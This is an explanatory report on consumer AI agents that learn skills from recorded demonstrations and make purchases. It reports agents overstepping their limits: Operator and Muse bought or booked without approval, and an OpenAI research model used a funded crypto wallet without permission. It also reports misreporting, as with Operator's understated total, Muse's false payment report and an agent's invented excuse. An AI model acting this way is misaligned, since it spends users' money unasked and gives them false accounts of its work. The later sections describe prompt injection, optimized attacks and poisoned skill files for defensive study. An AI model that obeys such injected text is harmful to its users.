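There is a reasonable case for treating a saved skill as standing consent. People record a purchase because they want the agent to repeat it, and they could have stopped recording at the review page if they wanted to place the orders themselves. The user had a chance to read the step "Click 'Place order' once" before saving the cartridge skill. An agent that asks for permission every time saves the user less work, and someone who sees the same question every month may start approving it without reading. Banks already send payments under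 standing orders without asking each time.

A bank's standing order specifies the recipient, the amount and the dates, but the cartridge skill has no end date, no limit on the number of orders and no maximum price unless the user gives one. The user had to place a real order to record the last step, so the recorded click is good evidence only that they wanted that cartridge on that day. Saving the skill adds little evidence that they agreed to later orders if they never opened the full text. If the product itself chooses the skill, as Claude does, the user may not have asked for a purchase.

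The case against buying is stronger when the agent has only a skill and no request from the user. A request to "order another black K210" authorizes a purchase, and the agent can reasonably rely on the skill for details such as the shop and the card. But the request doesn't clearly cover a price three and a half times the recorded one. A user who wants the agent to buy cartridges unprompted can authorize this separately, with limits on the price and the number of orders. The developer may still require confirmation before payment.

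### Do agents ask when a request is ambiguous?

An agent that doesn't know whether the user would accept a refilled cartridge can ask instead of guessing. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, cites a 1999 paper by Horvitz that listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the problems of software agents.

Guessing works badly when the missing information is specific to the user. *AmbiBench* (2026) gave phone agents instructions at four levels of clarity. One agent, AutoGLM, completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Some agents guessed part of what was missing and scored well on partial measures, but completed no tasks. These agents couldn't ask the user questions, so they could succeed only by guessing everything correctly. Fairy was weaker at carrying out tasks but could ask.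 It scored 26.2% with incomplete instructions and outperformed stronger agents on unclear tasks.

Agents don't always ask the user for missing information, even when they can. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes a simulated user who can answer certain questions. In one task, the agent has to prepare an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting it. *OSWorld 2.0* lists guessing instead of asking among the agents' main failures. On the six tasks that call for a question, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 averaged 43.1%, though both models now have stronger successors. These scores cover the whole task, so they don't show how often each model asked, and six tasks are too few for a firm comparison.

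There is less evidence on whether agents ask the user questions while following a demonstration. UI-Mate-27B did much better on a visa-related application from OSWorld 2.0 when it had a demonstration. But *UI-Mate* removed the task's original requirement to ask the user for this case study, so the result can't show whether the agent would have stopped to ask.

The model's questions also have to target the most important missing information. In one case, *HumanAgencyBench* deducts four of ten points if they don't. If the price has risen to $140, asking about the delivery date first doesn't help much.

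An agent can decide whether to ask by comparing the expected loss from a wrong guess with the inconvenience of interrupting the user. Suppose the refilled cartridge costs $38, the shop doesn't accept returns, and there is a 10% chance that the user won't use it. Buying it without asking then wastes $3.80 on average, which is probably worse than a short message. A 1% chance of wasting $2 costs only two cents on average and isn't worth a question. But this calculation depends on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty, so an agent that is wrongly confident won't ask.

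### Do agents follow a demonstration that no longer fits?

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents learn a rule from a video or just copy the actions. On 13 computer tasks, they compared agents' success in the exact situation shown in the video with their success on a new instance of the same task in the same application. The four weaker models' average success rate fell from 84.6% to 46.2%, so much of their success in the exact situation probably came from copying. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed all 13 tasks in the exact situation and averaged about 88% on the new instances. In a larger set of 37 tasks, their success changed little when the task moved to an application with a different layout.

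This is encouraging for users of the strongest models, but the demonstrated rule still applied in every new situation. A $140 cartridge tests something different, because the recorded steps still work and the agent has to recognize that the user might not want to buy it.

Other studies show that guidance can make an agent worse, as demonstrations did on a few tasks in *UI-Mate*. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found failures when agents retrieved the wrong skill, used a skill in the wrong context or followed it too rigidly. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a skill could replace a better method the model already had. On one exam-scheduling task, performance was 7.4 percentage points lower with skills than without them. These two studies looked mainly at technical work rather than online purchases, but a skill for buying cartridges could fail in similar ways.

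A skill can also become wrong without anyone editing it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes how changes in tools, data formats and surrounding workflows can invalidate a skill's assumptions. It notes that current systems mostly lack ways to detect this early, and suggests tracking each skill's success rate and retiring those that become unreliable. But if the user buys a cartridge only every few months, the skill may not run often enough to reveal a problem before an order goes wrong.

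### Ways to fill the gaps

Training a model on demonstrations that conflict with the screen, as the *UI-Mate* team did, should help when a button has moved or the checkout has an extra page. It helps much less with the $140 cartridge, because the page still has a working "Place order" button and nothing on it conflicts with the skill. The price conflicts only with a preference the user hasn't expressed.

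The user could state such preferences aloud while recording, for example, "I'm buying this because it's under $50, and I never buy refilled ones." Liu and colleagues' results suggest that words are most useful for criteria the screen doesn't show, although they tested written rules rather than speech. The main limitation is that people explain the choices they notice, so someone buying a $40 cartridge may not think to mention what to do if the price were $140.

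Several demonstrations can narrow down a rule such as a spending limit, but slowly. Purchases at $40 and $44 show only that the user was willing to pay $44. A recording in which the user sees a price of $140 and leaves suggests a limit between $44 and $140, if price was the reason. But few people would record a purchase they decided not to make. Typing "at most $50" is faster and more precise than demonstrating the limit.

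The user could also answer questions from the drafting model right after the recording, while they still remember the task. For the cartridge, these might cover the maximum price and whether substitutes are acceptable. The questions can't cover every change to the shop, so the agent still needs a way to check with the user during later runs.

Editing the drafted skill is probably the most useful remedy for preferences the user already knows about. OpenAI suggests adding hidden preferences, and *SkillsBench* recommends that skills include "applicability boundaries, not just preferred procedures". For the cartridge, the user could add:

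> Place an order only when the user asks for one in the current conversation. Stop and report if the total is above $50 or the original K210 is unavailable. Don't buy a refilled cartridge. Clear any box that adds a subscription or another product. Use the account's default address. If it differs from the address on the last order, ask.

These lines cover all four changes in the table, and they explain both how and when the agent may buy. The *UI-Mate* app stores a user's edits separately from the model's text so that neither overwrites the other. Without this separation, the line about the $50 limit could be lost when the user has the model redraft the workflow, which could be expensive.

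An agent may fail to carry out even a clear written rule. On computer tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests with video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rules but completed only 57.7% of the corresponding runs. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than working out a rule unaided, but the gap suggests that many failures came from execution rather than from misunderstanding the rule.

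The user's own limits can also go out of date. If the normal price of the cartridge rises to $55, the agent will stop at every order until the user changes the $50 limit. That is a nuisance, but a skill with no limit could do the user much more harm.

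## How do these models make mistakes when they buy, submit or pay?

The $50 limit in the cartridge skill matters only if an agent can spend money, and by late 2026 several consumer agents could. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026, and in the UK in November. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people had set it up by October 21, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives a lower figure from Meta's internal data, counting only people who gave Muse at least one prompt in a week.

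On November 13, OpenAI added a payment system for its personal agents, called Dots. It is available at first only to US subscribers on the Pro plan, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

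Other companies offer similar services. The start-up behind Instinct sells a personal assistant that can make reservations, and Amazon has a shopping tool that can buy a product once its price drops far enough. But KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

Most of the evidence on accidental transactions concerns computer-use agents in general. The public reports of mistaken purchases don't mention recorded demonstrations, so the evidence on agents taught by demonstration comes mainly from laboratory tests.

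### Six kinds of error

An agent can make mistakes at checkout even when no one is trying to deceive it. The table uses the cartridge order to illustrate six common kinds of error.

| Error | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item or quantity | Four cartridges arrive instead of one | The agent misreads the request or the quantity box |
| Purchase without approval | The user asks for the price, and the agent places an order | The agent treats buying as part of the task |
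| Duplicate order | The shop receives the same order twice | The page responds slowly, so the agent clicks again |
| Wrong data in a form | The cartridge goes to the old office | The agent accepts an address that the browser filled in |
| Wrong payee | Another seller gets the money | The agent picks the wrong name or makes up account details |
| False report of success | The agent reports an order that the shop rejected | The agent doesn't check the final page |

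One transaction can contain several of these errors, as OpenAI's first consumer browser agent demonstrated.

### The Operator grocery purchase

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, was testing Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it a delivery address, according to an article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and those accounts had credit cards saved in them.

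Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, more than twice the price on the other site. It declined an offer of Instacart membership but added a $3 tip and $3 for priority delivery. With a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, the total came to $31.43. Operator reported it as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

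OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests Operator had skipped them at other times too.

The statement doesn't explain the cause. Fowler had allowed Operator to add eggs to a cart, which may have contributed, since in most shopping tasks a full cart leads to an order. But he hadn't asked it to buy anything, and when he logged in, he hadn't considered that he was giving it access to his saved cards.

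### Mistakes in 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since Operator, but there are still reports of unapproved transactions. Waldvogel (2026) quotes a Reuters investigation from November 2026 in which a Meta employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Days later, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reported Meta's statement that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the store and saved a card. If the employee's report is accurate, Muse either failed to ask or treated something else as approval.

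Instinct has had similar problems. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct canceled a user's flight, made reservations that users hadn't authorized and left one user with a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. An agent can treat a reservation as harmless because it costs nothing at first, even though the user may be charged later for not turning up.

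An agent may also spend money that its user never offered. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model working on a cryptocurrency trading app needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free ones, it used a funded wallet without permission, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens had little real value, but the same behavior would be serious in a browser with several saved cards, one of which might belong to the user's employer.

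A user's approval doesn't always prevent a wrong order. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, who gave an agent a photo of a grocery list. The list didn't include eggs, but the agent put four cartons of 18 in the cart. Smith checked out the cart himself, and 72 eggs arrived.

When Smith asked for an explanation, the agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. After he pointed out that there was no such line, it said it had added the eggs for no reason. Neither answer is good evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its earlier action.

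The clearest duplicate order was a hotel booking. In The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, a journalist describes using Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica. According to an automated French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Muse reported that the payment had failed when it had actually gone through. After the journalist sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. But it had booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to prevent a second bill of $408 plus taxes and fees.

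Duplicate orders are hard to avoid from the screen alone. If an agent clicks "Place order" and gets an error message, the shop may have rejected the order, or it may have accepted the order but failed to load the next page. Clicking again fixes the first problem but places a second order if the first went through. The cartridge skill includes steps for clicking once and waiting for an order number, but none for what to do if no number appears. The agent should check the account's order history before trying again.

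Agents trained on demonstrations may be especially likely to place duplicate orders if they are bad at recognizing when a task is finished, as Lu and colleagues' video-trained model is.

Form errors can be harder to notice than an unexpected delivery. In Fowler's tests, Operator chose the wrong date on a calendar. It also missed a minus sign and read an internet plan that cost $13 a month less than Fowler's current one as costing $13 in total. A demonstration that shows someone checking the figures can prevent some form errors, as it did for the visa-related application in *UI-Mate*.

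Public reports of an agent paying the wrong person are scarce, perhaps partly because developers restrict the riskiest payments. For instance, AARP reported that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's agent to refuse bank transfers. The closest well-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The model wasn't filling in a payment form itself, but an agent that does could invent account details in the same way.

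False reports make all these errors harder to correct. Muse's false report of a failed payment could have led the journalist to book again elsewhere. After a false report of success, the user stops looking for a problem. *StressWeb* found that altered web pages can make these false reports of success more likely.

Agents can also make commitments as sellers. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a man who used Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup, but the man didn't realize that someone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorization he had already given. A user who lets an agent "handle" a sale may want it to exchange messages with buyers but not to make the final agreement.

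An agent can also cause problems when it fails to finish a task. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026) reports that a start-up founder asked a Dot, an OpenAI agent, to organize an office move. When it asked him questions, he told it to manage by itself. Over several days it sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers but never confirmed a mover. Telling an agent to stop asking questions doesn't give it the missing information, and this one seems to have sent many of its questions to other people instead.

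### Why incidents don't give an error rate

These cases show that each kind of error can happen, but not how often. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many purchases the agents made, and the companies have not published that number. It can't be calculated from Meta's figures on users and average purchase size, because they don't include the total amount spent.

It is also unclear what share of errors becomes public. If N is the number of purchases, k the number of publicly reported errors and f the share of errors that people report publicly, then the error rate is

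k / (f × N).

Suppose there are 20 public reports of purchase errors. If the models made 10 million purchases and one in ten errors was reported, the error rate is 0.002%. If they made one million purchases and one in a thousand errors was reported, it is 2%. Both sets of assumptions seem possible, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

The reports are also a skewed sample. Journalists test new products and write about the failures, and a story about 72 eggs spreads more easily than one about an agent that paid $4 too much for a cable. The entry for the Operator purchase in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, is based on a single report and might not exist if Fowler hadn't been a columnist.

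The companies could measure these errors much better using their own records of orders, cancellations and complaints, though those records would miss errors that users never noticed. A useful study would also need to compare the models with people shopping for themselves, who also order the wrong size and click twice on slow pages.

### Tests of harmful mistakes

Controlled tests avoid the problem of the unknown total because researchers choose the tasks and inspect every attempt. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for the agent that bought the eggs, describes an early test in which the company ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks similar to those it expected from users. The model made 13 harmful errors, and eight were easy to reverse. The other five were more serious or harder to undo, and included emailing the wrong person, ordering the wrong food and setting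 the wrong date for a medication reminder.

Five serious errors in 100 tasks is a fairly high rate, but the test was small and the model is now very old. The true rate for such tasks could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The test excluded the confirmation steps that OpenAI added before release, so it measured what the model would do unsupervised.

Researchers have since built benchmarks that measure harm as well as task success. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) tested desktop agents on 150 tasks, a third of which checked for harmful mistakes with no malicious user or attacker involved. The agents occasionally took unsafe actions on these tasks.

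*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rates, but its 90 tasks tested specifically whether agents would keep pursuing a goal when the context made it unsafe, the instructions were ambiguous, or the goal was contradictory or impossible. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases on average. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke it, so an ordinary user would see it far less often. Still, it is a likely cause of unapproved purchases, because an agent focused on finishing a task may treat a missing approval as an obstacle to get around.

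*RealGUINoise*, which used newer models, suggests that test conditions strongly affect results. Claude's computer-use agent failed to avoid unsafe actions and consequences about 15 times as often on noisy screens as on clean ones. A developer who tests an agent only on clean copies of websites could greatly underestimate how often it will make harmful mistakes on real ones.

None of these four tests gave the agents demonstrations, which could plausibly raise or lower the error rate. A skill that includes a final check, like the restaurant skill in *Work2Skill*, should prevent some wrong bookings. But a skill that ends in "Place order" could make an agent more likely to buy when the user only wanted a price. A good test would give the same agent requests to buy and requests for a price, with and without the skill, and count the unwanted orders.

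### How agents choose what to buy

An agent can avoid all of these errors when it buys something and still choose badly. The eggs Operator bought were a poor choice even apart from the missing approval. To study such choices, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had vision-language models buy products from it (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Because position was random, any effect it had on the agents' choices couldn't be due to better products being at the top.

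All the models favored products in the top row but preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose ones the shop endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings also made them more likely to choose a product, as they would with human shoppers, but the size of these effects varied sharply between models. Two users who give the same instruction to different agents may therefore get different products, for reasons unrelated to what either wants.

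The shop controls the order of its results, so it can influence what agents buy when they prefer the top row. The agent's maker may also have an interest in which product the agent chooses. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov. That is a reason to test whether Muse favors paying businesses, though it doesn't show that Muse does.

Agents also tend to stop looking too early. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with businesses' agents. The customers' agents searched for suitable businesses, received proposals and decided which one to pay. Some models came close to the best possible results when the search was ideal, but did much worse as the market grew.

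All the models had a severe bias toward the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer models may compare offers more carefully. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* also didn't have to operate a website. Neither experiment gave the agents demonstrations, which could help or make things worse. The skill can include a comparison of three sellers if the user makes one in the recording. But if the user clicks the first result, the drafting model may turn that arbitrary choice into a rule, which the agent will then follow for every later order.

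### Why a small error rate can be expensive

When a chatbot recommends the wrong cartridge, the user can notice the mistake before paying, but an agent that buys it has already spent the money. The expected loss is therefore higher with the agent, even if both make mistakes at the same rate.

Let p_r be the probability of an error the user can reverse, and c the average cost of reversing it. Let p_i be the probability of an irreversible error, and L the average loss from one. The expected loss per purchase is

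E = p_r × c + p_i × L.

Suppose an agent makes $200 purchases, about the average reported for Muse, and gets 2% of them wrong. These error rates and costs are only illustrative. Three quarters of the errors are reversible and cost $15 each in return postage and the user's time. The rest lose the full $200. Then

E = 0.015 × $15 + 0.005 × $200 = $0.225 + $1.00 ≈ $1.23.

The irreversible errors are a quarter of the total but account for about 82% of the expected loss. If the agent instead gave a wrong recommendation 2% of the time, and the user always caught it by spending 30 cents' worth of time, the expected loss would be 0.6 cents. A user who followed the bad advice would lose more.

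At an expected loss of $1.23 per purchase, the agent may still be worth using. If it saves ten minutes and the user values their time at $20 an hour, the benefit is about $3.33. But the loss from an irreversible error grows with the price. Under the same assumptions, the expected loss exceeds the benefit once the purchase costs more than about $620. For a $2,000 non-refundable flight, the expected loss is $10.23, so an error rate that is acceptable for printer cartridges can be too high for travel.

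The calculation also suggests that developers should concentrate on making errors reversible. Halving both error rates would reduce the expected loss on a $200 purchase from $1.23 to about 61 cents. Making every error reversible, without changing the error rates, would reduce it to 30 cents. The difference would be larger for more expensive purchases.

Whether a mistaken purchase can be reversed depends partly on the shop's returns policy. The user also has to notice the mistake in time, which is harder after a false report from the model, and the bank may treat the purchase as authorized, as Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* warns. When the model submits a form, the loss may have little to do with any payment. An applicant could lose a job or a trip because of a wrong figure in a visa application, even if the filing fee was small.

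Average losses also may not show how often a regular user will have a bad experience. Someone who makes 50 purchases a year with this agent has about a 22% chance of at least one irreversible error (1 − 0.995^50), assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, because millions of people can use the same model. If it misreads a redesigned checkout page, it could place thousands of wrong orders on the same day. People shopping for themselves are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

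Poor choices can cost more than any of these errors because they can affect every order. Suppose sellers' prices for the same product are spread evenly between $180 and $220. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $200 on average, while one that takes the cheapest of three offers pays $190. The extra $10 per purchase is about eight times the expected loss from the accidental errors in the example. The user would probably never report this extra cost, because the right product arrived at a price that looked normal.

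## How can a web page turn the model against its user?

An agent can accept the first offer or book the same hotel room twice without anyone tricking it. But the owner of a web page, or anyone who can post text on it, may profit from an agent's mistakes and try to cause them. They can put instructions for the agent on the page, run a fake shop, or design a real shop so that customers spend more than they meant to.

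### Why pages have so much influence

The software joins the user's instruction g and the current screen o into one long input for a single network, even though they are separate variables in the policy π_θ(a | g, h, o). Developers can mark which part came from the user and train the model to give that part more authority, but the model still has to infer whose instructions to follow and can get this wrong.

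An agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page. To place an order, for example, it has to follow the checkout form's instructions to enter a postcode and choose a delivery date. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++* that button labels, menus and help text are full of legitimate instructions, which makes hostile ones harder to pick out.

The agent also works in a browser where the user is already logged in, so websites accept its clicks as the user's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that any agent that can read private data and act for its user is exposed to such attacks. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one malicious email can affect every agent that summarizes an inbox containing it.

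Learning from demonstrations probably does little to protect a model from hostile pages. People who record tasks mostly visit ordinary pages, so their recordings contain few examples of someone refusing a hostile instruction. *UI-Mate* trains its model to rely on the live screen over the demonstrated steps, which also gives the page more influence over what the model does.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text or an image on a page that the model treats as an instruction, although it doesn't come from the user. Chen and colleagues, who work at Perplexity and two universities, collected real cases from pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. They started with about 1.1 million pages that their filters had flagged as suspicious. Three AI models judged each page twice, and 58,036 pages got at least four of the six votes for containing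 an injection. These numbers don't show how common injections are on the web, because the pages had been filtered first.

The final collection has 38,675 attacked pages, of which 32,187 contain injections from live websites and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. The attacker wanted the agent to take an unauthorized action in 43% of them and to reveal data in 18%. About a quarter of the injections were in content that a site's users had posted, so even an honest shop's page can contain one.

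The team tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment with invented private data. The original injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks. The team then had AI models revise each failed injection, using the agent's responses as feedback, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five models, several of which were older or smaller.

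Many of these attacks only changed the answer the agent gave. Attacks that had to change something in an account or application, which are closer to an unwanted purchase, succeeded 7.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5. A real attacker usually can't watch a stranger's agent fail and try again 60 times, but could practice on their own copy of the same product. The success rates for the revised attacks are therefore probably too high for an ordinary shopping trip, while those for the original attacks are lower than a determined attacker could achieve.

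This gap also helps explain why published attack success rates differ so much. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) ran 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded, though with that sample the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Other recent papers reported rates of 42% to 98%. Saban found that these figures came mostly from retired models and the most vulnerable model in each paper, and attributed much of the remaining difference to attack text that researchers optimized automatically.

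### What the developers report

Anthropic published the following results in September 2026. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number in parentheses is how many scenarios had at least one success.

| Model | Browser, no injection safeguards | Browser, with safeguards | Computer use, no injection safeguards | Computer use, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
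| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the company's automated injection attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sent its personal agents, Dots, 16,600 malicious emails in 100 simulated runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. With only 100 runs, the true success rate could still be about 3% per run. Human testers found some weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and sought approval, and OpenAI tightened its rules in response. OpenAI says the remaining known attacks mostly need a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

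Both companies also report results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with about 1,800 attacks from public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison isn't exact because the companies' models ran with different safeguards. The benchmark also mixes coding, tool use and computer use, and in computer use alone, attackers had a 4.1% chance against Fable 5.1.

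Anthropic's 0.28% for Sonnet 5 in the browser can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' 30.7%, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's testers developed their browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and made ten attempts per scenario without revising the attacks for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's computer-use test is closer to Chen and colleagues' method, since the attacker optimizes against the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. In that test, at least one attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded in four of the 14 scenarios (29%), close to Chen and colleagues' result.

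The average in the computer-use test can also mislead, because Sonnet 5's weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios where the risk is much higher than 2.25%. Every attempt failed in ten of the 14 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 2.25% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 99% of scenarios (1 − 0.9775^200).

OpenAI uses versions of the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, for both training and testing, so an outsider with other methods might succeed more often than GPT-Red did in the company's internal tests. Some developers published even less. A VentureBeat comparison from around mid-2026 listed no injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

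Browser agents have still become much harder to hijack. In Anthropic's first tests of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without added protections (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, but that some succeeded in a later test of 110 scenarios when Anthropic switched the safeguards off. A perfect score therefore applies only to the attacks in that test. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

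### Fake shops and phishing pages

A fake shop can defraud the user even when the agent stays on task. The user asks for a cartridge, the agent pays for one, and nothing arrives. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case from 2026 in which the top sponsored result on Google led to a fake store posing as the supermarket chain ALDI. It offered a television on wheels for $86.53, with false claims of scarcity and made-up certificates. The real ALDI didn't sell the product.

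The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages on their own computers, so that agents could use them without losing real money. They tested six models in the same browser agent, with requests an ordinary user might make. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, going through with the payment or other harmful step in 11% of cases, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst, at 35%. The models also completed 94% to 100% of tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't avoiding scams simply by refusing to act.

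The agents complied with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The compliance rate was 31% for shops that never deliver and 26% for subscription traps. A likely reason for the difference between payments and credentials is that an unexpected request for a password is a familiar warning sign, while a payment is what the user asked the agent to make.

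In 45% of the cases where the agent went ahead, it had first mentioned a specific risk, such as a deposit that went to a private person and didn't count toward the rental. It usually justified going ahead by citing the user's request. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the same models identified 97% of the scam sites. A request to "order a black K210" can therefore lead an agent to accept terms that it would have called fraudulent if the user had asked about them.

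*ScamWorld* has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents are easier to cheat than people. The researchers made sure each site showed a warning sign before the final step, which meant adding one to about half of them. A well-made fake shop may show no sign until the order fails to arrive, so agents could do worse there than in the test. On the other hand, every test began on a scam site, and a careful agent might rarely visit one.

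A demonstration may offer some protection here. The cartridge skill names the shop, so an agent that follows it has no reason to click on an advertisement for a cheaper seller. A recording that starts with a web search lacks this protection.

### Designs that steer buyers

Real shops can also use designs known as dark patterns to push customers toward choices they didn't intend. Common examples are pre-ticked boxes, countdown timers and fees that appear only at the last step. Hidden fees were probably why Operator underreported the cost of the eggs it bought.

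*DECEPTICON* (2025), a benchmark of dark patterns, gave agents and 200 human participants the same tasks, without telling the participants about the dark patterns. The designs steered people to the outcome the designer intended in 31.0% of tasks on generated pages and 33.4% on pages from real websites, compared with over 70% on both for agents. Larger models and models that reasoned more were easier to steer, perhaps because they processed more of the persuasive text and generated reasons to act on it. The models tested were from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

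The gap between models and the average shopper may also be smaller than it looks, because less experienced shoppers might fall for more of the designs than the people tested. The participants in *DECEPTICON* had experience navigating the web. In *SusBench* (2025), a similar study of shopping tasks, the 29 human participants had a median age of 25 and all shopped online at least once a week.

People and agents seem to fail for different reasons. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people relied on habit, for example by accepting a forced registration as normal, while agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. When agents avoided a trap, it was often only because the shortest path to the goal happened to miss it. Agents avoided more traps when a person watched them. But the observers focused on the agent's path and became less aware of the dark patterns, which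 is a reason not to rely too heavily on a user's final approval.

Some deceptive designs work without the agent clicking on anything. The shopping tests in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) include a website that quietly adds items to the cart. An agent would catch this if it carefully checked the second step of the cartridge skill, which requires the cart to list the right cartridge "and nothing else".

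A recording can also make a dark pattern permanent. If the user overlooks a pre-ticked box for a $6 protection plan while recording, the skill may include the plan, and the agent will then buy it with every order.

### Poisoned recordings and shared skills

A recording captures whatever is on the screen, including text from strangers. Suppose a review on the product page contains a hostile instruction when the user records the cartridge purchase. If the drafting model mistakes that instruction for part of the procedure, it ends up in the skill, and the agent reads it as guidance before every later order. Deleting the review from the shop's page wouldn't remove the instruction from the skill.

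An injection is much more valuable to an attacker if it gets into a skill, because it only has to get past the drafting model once, while an injection on a page has to work again on each visit. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the page misleads the agent on about one visit in a hundred. The poisoned skill affects about one user in a hundred, but it can affect every order that user places.

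Researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain. Chen and colleagues showed that models follow hostile text in web pages, and Saban showed that they can also follow it in skills. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had resisted all 140 browser attacks, but handwritten attacks in skill files succeeded against them at rates of up to 100% on a coding benchmark. Such attacks can be hard to filter out because the same text may be harmful or legitimate depending on the context. This was true of 41 of the 71 injections in *Skill-Inject* (2026), another benchmark of hostile skill files.

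Two steps in this attack are inferences from these results: that a hostile page in a recording could produce a hostile line in the finished skill, and that the line would lead to wrong purchases. A good drafting model might discard the review, and a user who read the skill before saving it might spot the line.

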